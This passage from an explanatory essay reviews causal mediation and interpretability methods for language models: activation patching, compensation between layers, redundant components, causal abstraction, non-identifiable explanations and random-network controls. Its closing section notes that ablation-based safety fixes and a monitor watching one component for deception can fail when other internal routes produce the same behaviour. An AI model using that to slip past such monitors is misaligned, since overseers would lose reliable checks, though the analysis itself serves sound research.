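Both versions are called the "natural indirect effect". In the example, Pearl's definition gives 2, while Andrews and Didelez's gives 4. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the mediator accounts for either 40% or 80% of the total effect. The "recovery" that Asiaee measured in GPT-2 Small is a percentage under Pearl's definition, because Asiaee copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Swapping the labels "treatment" and "control" also swaps the two versions, so a study should state which run received the patch.

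The difference is greatest when the routes depend completely on each other or duplicate each other. Suppose $M = T$ and the output is either 0 or 1.

| When $Y$ is 1 | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect, patching into control run | Indirect effect, patching into treated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if $T$ and $M$ are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If either $T$ or $M$ is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

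Pearl's patient fits the upper row if aspirin alone does nothing for her. In that row, a researcher who patched only into the control run would conclude that the mediator was irrelevant, although the effect disappears without it. In the lower row, patching only into the treated run would lead to the same conclusion, although the mediator can produce the whole effect alone. Running both patches distinguishes the two cases.

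### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to carry out this full analysis on language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They note that Holland's fundamental problem does not affect their analysis.

In one experiment, Vig and colleagues used 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that", built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. The treatment replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio to 13.1. Effects are measured as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt is over 90. The average total effect was 112 for GPT-2 Small and only 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so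 the effect comes from training.

This total effect includes more than bias, because any competent model should give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "The man said that". If GPT-2 had given the two words equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would still have risen from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of about 12. A mediator of this effect may therefore carry only the information that a man is male.

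The other experiment by Vig and colleagues isolates bias better. A prompt such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he". A model that didn't associate either job with a gender should respond little to this change. On all 160 examples, the total effect was 0.12 for GPT-2 Small and 0.66 for the largest GPT-2. It was 0.25 and 1.05 after Vig and colleagues removed the examples with negative effects and the weakest quarter of those with positive effects.

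They then patched attention heads, replacing the weights that determine how much each head draws from each earlier word. The heads with large indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, a set of 10 heads had as large an effect as all 144 together. The other 134 may still matter, since many of them reduce the effect and partly cancel the rest.

The direct and indirect effects of the heads nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is far from linear. To find out why, they compared the two directions of patching for every head and example. The results lay close to a line with a slope of 1.04 ($R^2 = 0.78$), so there was little interaction. Patching a single head makes only a small change, and small changes seldom interact much, but the sum was also close to the total when they patched all the heads at once.

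The neurons seemed to behave differently. Patching every neuron at the profession's position is the same as replacing the word, so it gives the full effect of 112 in GPT-2 Small, but the neurons' separate effects add up to only 4. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act together to amplify bias. However, measuring effects as ratios could produce much of this gap even if the neurons don't interact. If ten components each double the ratio, whatever the others do, each has an effect of 1 alone, and these effects sum to 10. Together, the components multiply the ratio by 1,024, which is an effect of 1,023. On a logarithmic scale, the ten separate effects would add up exactly to the combined effect.

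### From single mediators to paths

Patching has since become routine. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the indirect effect after patching as a common measure in causal studies of networks. The outcome is often the difference between two answers instead of their ratio. Some researchers add random noise to the input's representation and test which activations matter, a variant called *causal tracing*. Others chain many mediators into circuits.

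*Path patching* measures the effect carried by particular connections. For example, a researcher can copy a head's treated activation into the input of one later head, while every other component still receives the control value. Pearl had already defined such *path-specific effects* for people, and showed that some of them cannot be identified even under assumptions strong enough to identify direct and indirect effects. In a network, a researcher can compute each of these effects by running the model with chosen values set at chosen places.

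### Layers that compensate

In an ablation experiment, the treatment is instead the removal of a layer's contribution, and the mediators are the layers after it. The *direct effect* of the ablation is the change in the output when every later layer keeps its original activation. The *total effect* also includes the later layers' responses.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. They tested a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The outcome was the score of the model's most likely next token.

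They measured a layer's direct effect using the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, from which the network computes its final scores. They held the final rescaling step fixed so that they could calculate the layer's own contribution to the score from that vector. They measured the total effect using resampling ablation with 15 other prompts.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they call the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest after ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer contributed 10 points, ablating it would have a direct effect of −10, the later layers would add back 7, and the total effect would be −3.

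When layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and most of the compensation came from the MLPs. This pattern did not hold for early layers. Ablating them had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer mainly through later layers.

A total effect near zero can have different causes. Suppose a layer adds 5 points and a later layer always subtracts whatever the earlier one added. Together they contribute 0, whether or not the earlier layer is ablated. If the later layer instead adds 5 points only when the earlier layer doesn't, together they contribute 5 in both cases. The total effect of the ablation is zero in both examples, so you have to measure each layer's contribution separately to tell whether the network erased the signal or replaced it.

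Researchers had earlier seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout and say this disproves the suggestion. It shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components and so favors networks that can still work without them. They studied whole layers of one model on one kind of question, so the 70% figure may not apply elsewhere.

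Compensation is a version of a problem that Mueller calls *overdetermination*. If two components are each enough to produce an answer, ablating either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a search that tests components one at a time will miss both. Ablating them together would reveal them, but there are many possible pairs to test, and testing pairs may not be enough because a backup may have its own backup.

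### Choosing the effect and the outcome

A developer who wants to delete a layer to save computing time needs the total effect of the ablation, because the later layers will also compensate in the deployed model. A researcher who asks which layer supplied "baseball" in the intact model needs each layer's direct contribution in that run. For a change in the prompt, patching the control activation into the treated run measures how much of the effect would disappear if the head did not respond to the change, while patching the treated activation into the control run measures how much of the effect the head's response would produce alone.

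The outcome can be an activation inside the network instead of the model's final answer. Mueller gives an example from a Pythia model with 70 million weights, which can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had traced this behaviour to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. The study kept only components with a large enough effect on the final answer, so it did not find what activates the feature. Mueller used the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

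Such a chain doesn't show that the first link affects the last. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. So to find out whether a number feature in layer 0 affects the model's final answer, a researcher has to patch that feature and measure the answer itself.

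## From a measured effect to a claimed mechanism

A researcher who patches a feature and measures the model's answer is asking what difference a named cause makes compared with a stated alternative. Holland's framework was built for this kind of question. Interpretability researchers often start from the effect instead. A model has answered "Mary", and they want to know what inside it produced that answer, and by what steps. Holland declined to build a theory of the causes of a given effect, because people can endlessly revise their accounts of what those causes are.

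His caution still applies to a frozen network, even though a researcher can run any edit she can specify. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and equations. But we lack a description short enough to understand, and a reason to prefer it to other short descriptions that fit the same facts.

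### When either of two components is enough

Mueller illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so her throw has zero effect, and so does Billy's. Both zeros are correct, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

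Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the empty space where the bottle stood. Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. But the potential outcomes are the same as before, since the bottle still breaks if either child throws, and not otherwise. So we can't tell who broke it from a table of what happens under all four combinations of throws. We have to look at what happened between the throws and the bottle breaking, such as whether Billy's rock touched the glass.

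In a network, redundancy can be a matter of degree. Suppose two neurons, $A_1$ and $A_2$, are each either on (1) or off (0), and the model answers "Paris" with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6A_1 + 6A_2 - 3)}}.$$

With both neurons on, the probability is 99.99%. Ablating either one lowers it by 4.7 points, to 95.3%, but ablating both lowers it by 95.2 points. A researcher who keeps only components with effects of at least 10 points would discard both neurons. Mueller answers the objection that redundancy matters only for all-or-nothing causes by pointing out that researchers measure effects on a continuous scale but then use thresholds like this one to decide which components belong to the circuit.

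In Hall's second case, called *preemption*, one cause produces the effect before the other can. Mueller classes the Hydra effect and the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as examples, since the later component acts only when the earlier one is missing. He says ablating one component at a time would find the first component and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the first.

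Mueller considers several remedies. Testing every combination of components would take far too many runs. A greedy search, which adds one component at a time and keeps whichever helps most, takes few enough runs to be practical, but it can fail at the first step if ablating each component alone has an effect near zero.

He therefore recommends injecting activations as well as ablating them, which is the same idea as patching in both directions. If both neurons in the example are initially off, turning on either one raises the probability from 4.7% to 95.3%, so a search by injection finds both. Using both methods can still miss components. Suppose an answer requires at least one of $A_1$ and $A_2$ and at least one of $A_3$ and $A_4$. With all four on, ablating any one changes nothing, and with all four off, turning on any one changes nothing. Only editing them in pairs reveals what they do.

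The choice of data and outcome can also help. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name countries. They look redundant on questions about capital cities, but prompts about rivers or elections would separate them. The choice of outcome matters in the "Paris" example, where each ablation lowers the log-odds by 6 and ablating both lowers them by 12. A researcher who measured log-odds instead of probabilities would have found both neurons by ablating each one separately.

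Mueller argues that researchers who accept missing a few components for a quicker search could miss the same kinds of feature repeatedly, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. It is unclear how often this happens. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, since developers can often remove many weights with little loss of performance. But when Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous redundancy of the Suzy-and-Billy kind in a large language model. He adds that when components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so each component remains detectable. He proposes building small networks with known redundancies to test search methods.

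### Checking the steps of an algorithm

A researcher could list every component and still not know what they compute. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a complicated system. To apply it to a network, a researcher states which neurons hold each variable of the algorithm. She may ignore some neurons, treat several as one variable, and treat many different activations as the same value.

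The last of these affects which causal claims are true. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but it would have pecked at a scarlet one too, so "the target was red" explains the peck better than "the target was crimson". In Holland's terms, crimson has an effect relative to blue but none relative to scarlet.

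Their main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. One algorithm for this checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two results are the same. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons hold the first result and four others hold the second. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher performs an *interchange intervention*:

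1. She picks a base input, say square, pentagon, square, triangle. Neither pair matches, so the answer is True.
2. She picks a source input, say triangle, triangle, pentagon, pentagon. Both pairs match, so the answer is again True.
3. She runs the algorithm on the base input, but sets the variable for the second pair to its value on the source input. The first pair doesn't match and the second now counts as matching, so the algorithm returns False.
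4. She runs the network on the base input, but overwrites the four neurons assigned to that variable with their activations from the source input.
5. She checks whether the network also returns False.

The fourth step is ordinary activation patching. The test is more demanding than measuring a patch's effect because the algorithm predicts the result in advance. Here it predicts an answer that the network gives to neither input alone. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and source inputs are always identical, it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

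### One network, many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm with perfect interchange accuracy is the only one with that accuracy, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. At least two simple algorithms do this. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then returns 1 if both are true; the other computes "only A" and "only B", then returns 1 if either is true.

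| Inputs A, B | "A or B", "not both" | "Only A", "only B" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Interpretability researchers look for explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. There were an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 for what appears to be the same count, and the text doesn't explain the difference.) Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried the two algorithms in the table and found that both fitted, with 159 ways to place them in the neurons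 with perfect interchange accuracy.

They repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. They examined only the sparser circuits in these searches, so the counts of circuit interpretations are lower bounds. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

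These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different place as a separate, incompatible explanation. If adding any combination of five idle connections to a perfect circuit leaves its output unchanged, that one circuit is counted as 32. But the two XOR algorithms involve different intermediate computations, and perfect interchange accuracy didn't distinguish between them. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

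We also don't know how far the results apply to language models. In one larger test, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They had made those layers only three neurons wide so that they could search them. They admit that the problem may not arise in large models, but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

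Some of the ambiguity comes from asking too few questions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, define an interpretability task by the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation $e$ minimises the average error

$$L(e) = E_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

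where the questions $q$ come from a stated distribution and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The task is *identifiable* if only one explanation achieves the minimum, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

We can apply this to a network in which either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce an output of 1.

| Question | Network | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either does it" |
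|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual test of a circuit checks whether it works without the other components, and the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B both pass. Testing each explanation on all four combinations of A and B being present or absent shows that "A does it" and "B does it" are each wrong 25% of the time, while "either does it" is never wrong. However, the two rocks produce the same table. It doesn't show whether both components contributed on a given run or one preempted the other. To settle that, a researcher would also have to examine intermediate activations.

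### Maps that supply the algorithm

The placements that Méloux and colleagues tested assign whole neurons to each variable. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised for finding directions the network doesn't use, allows more freedom. It rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates between two runs, and converts the result back. Writing $\phi$ for the conversion, which must be reversible, and $h$ for the layer's activations, the edited state is

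$$\tilde{h} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{some coordinates of } \phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of } \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Researchers usually restrict the *alignment map* $\phi$ to a rotation or something similar. This restriction fits the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks store concepts along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine the effect of dropping the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

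The XOR table shows the problem with an unrestricted map. Suppose a layer holds only a copy of A and B, and later layers do all the computing. The map can relabel the state (0, 0) as "A or B is 0, not both is 1", and so on down the table, adding a small mark to distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). An interchange may then require a combination that no input produces, such as 0 for both variables, for which the algorithm returns 0. The map can assign this combination to any spare activation state from which the later layers also return 0. Every interchange now succeeds, although the map computed "A or B" and "not both" and the layer computed neither.

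Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions.

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

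Under these assumptions, the existence of a perfect map is no evidence of how the network works. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find the map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity, from single neurons through linear maps to small reversible neural networks.

On the task with matching pairs, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer of a trained network. A researcher might take this drop as evidence of where the comparisons happen. With the most complex maps, however, the difference between layers disappeared. These maps also achieved over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which only copies the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

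They then turned to the sentences about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order Mary, John, Mary or Mary, John, John, and it returns the name that doesn't repeat. Among the Pythia models they tested, those with 31 and 70 million weights never learn this task. Complex maps aligned the algorithm with all the models, and the alignment was perfect before the models were trained. The maps succeeded on models that couldn't do the task because the map, not the model, learned to find states that lead to the right names.

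One reply is to keep the maps linear. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as we would expect if they detect real learning. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Other work suggests that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps could miss those. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since the 159 placements in the XOR network used only whole neurons.

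A better reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. A map that works as a lookup table has no entries for new names. They call their own theorem a form of extreme overfitting and conclude that generalisation should be central to such analyses. Testing on new sentences is not enough, because the same maps did well on unseen sentences with names from the training set. An ordinary held-out test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

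### Discoveries in untrained networks

Complex maps also fit networks with random weights, so a researcher can use such networks as a control. The Dead Salmons paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The neuroscientists had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

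Méloux and colleagues list similar results for most kinds of interpretability method. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models, and maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can look equally convincing after its weights are randomised. In their own example, they ran 300 film reviews through an untrained copy of the language model BERT. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. An untrained network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the probe can still pick up traces of words such as "awful".

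They propose a test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a probe. She then randomises the weights $B$ times, applies the whole method afresh each time and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT with 20 randomised copies, probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat the probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. They report that its final layers beat the randomised versions, but they describe a change in fit from 0.12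 to 0.38 as a decrease, so either the description or one of the figures must be wrong.

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. Under the simplest correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers, each would need a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies. Testing each layer with only 20 copies would repeat a mild form of the salmon mistake.

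Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Beating one shows that the method has found something produced by training, but not that the method has described it correctly. The trained XOR network could easily beat its randomised copies under both algorithms in the table.

The paper also sets out the limits of mediation analysis. Once the model and the intervention are specified, a component's indirect effect has a single value, which researchers can find by running the network. Whether the mechanism resides in that component is not identifiable, because other routes may be enough to produce the same behaviour. Exact unit-level effects therefore help researchers eliminate explanations. A researcher can establish beyond reasonable doubt that an explanation is false if it predicts the wrong result for an edit, but which explanations survive depends on the edits she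 has tried and the explanations she has thought of.

### Stating what a claim assumes

Claiming a mechanism therefore requires assumptions as well as measurements. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers in the field rarely state them. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A high score shows that an explanation fits the tests, but it is evidence against rival explanations only with an added assumption. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components include every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate dormant routes, and the outcome measure captures the behaviour of interest.

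Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were written to criticise existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit shows that some well-known papers don't fully state their identification assumptions, but it can't show how common this is.

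A second audit covered 30 papers, again chosen deliberately. Two coders worked independently and found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, and such a section would normally be in the main text. The zero out of 30 therefore adds very little to the zero out of ten.

The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same code to 57% of papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. When another coder recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the settled codes was 0.08. The number of papers that substitute a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because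 clear statements of assumptions would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts. They want a paper to say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, offer a test or sensitivity analysis for the core assumptions, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. Economists already work roughly like this, and Panossian did something similar when he registered both halves of SUTVA before his experiment. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in such sections mechanically. A stated assumption can still be false, but readers can see what to test. Makelov and colleagues, and later Leask and colleagues, each had to work out an unstated assumption before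 they could show that it might fail.

Many researchers would reply that a method that works needs no such guarantee. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously in both papers and adopt a version of it in the second, where they treat explanations as tools for prediction and control. They interpret the dispute over distributed alignment search the same way. Wu and colleagues could defend the method by arguing that its directions predict and change behaviour, whether or not the network normally uses them.

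Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the researcher claims. Suppose a developer ablates a component and finds that compliance with harmful requests falls from 20% to 2% on a random sample of users' prompts. If she wants to reduce compliance on similar prompts, this result is enough. She doesn't need to show that the component is the only mechanism of compliance. Locating a mechanism may not help with the practical task anyway. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the components with the largest measured effects on a fact were not the best places to edit it.

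Now suppose she announces that she has removed the model's ability to comply. This claim covers prompts unlike any in her sample, including those written by people trying to get round the change. If a second component can produce the same behaviour and her prompts rarely activate it, the ablation will have worked in every test but will fail against those people's prompts. A monitor that watches one component for signs of deception has the same weakness. "It works in practice" is then a prediction about new conditions, and it assumes that no other route to the behaviour matters there. That is one of the three assumptions that Lin and Liu would have her write down.

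Their rule already exempts papers that make no causal claim, but it treats all causal claims alike. The rule would be more useful if its requirements varied with the claim. A claim that an edit changed the output on listed prompts needs little more than the exact edit and the prompts. A claim that the edit will work elsewhere needs evidence from prompts chosen to differ from the originals. Authors who call something "the mechanism" should say which rival explanations they tested and what result would have favoured each one.
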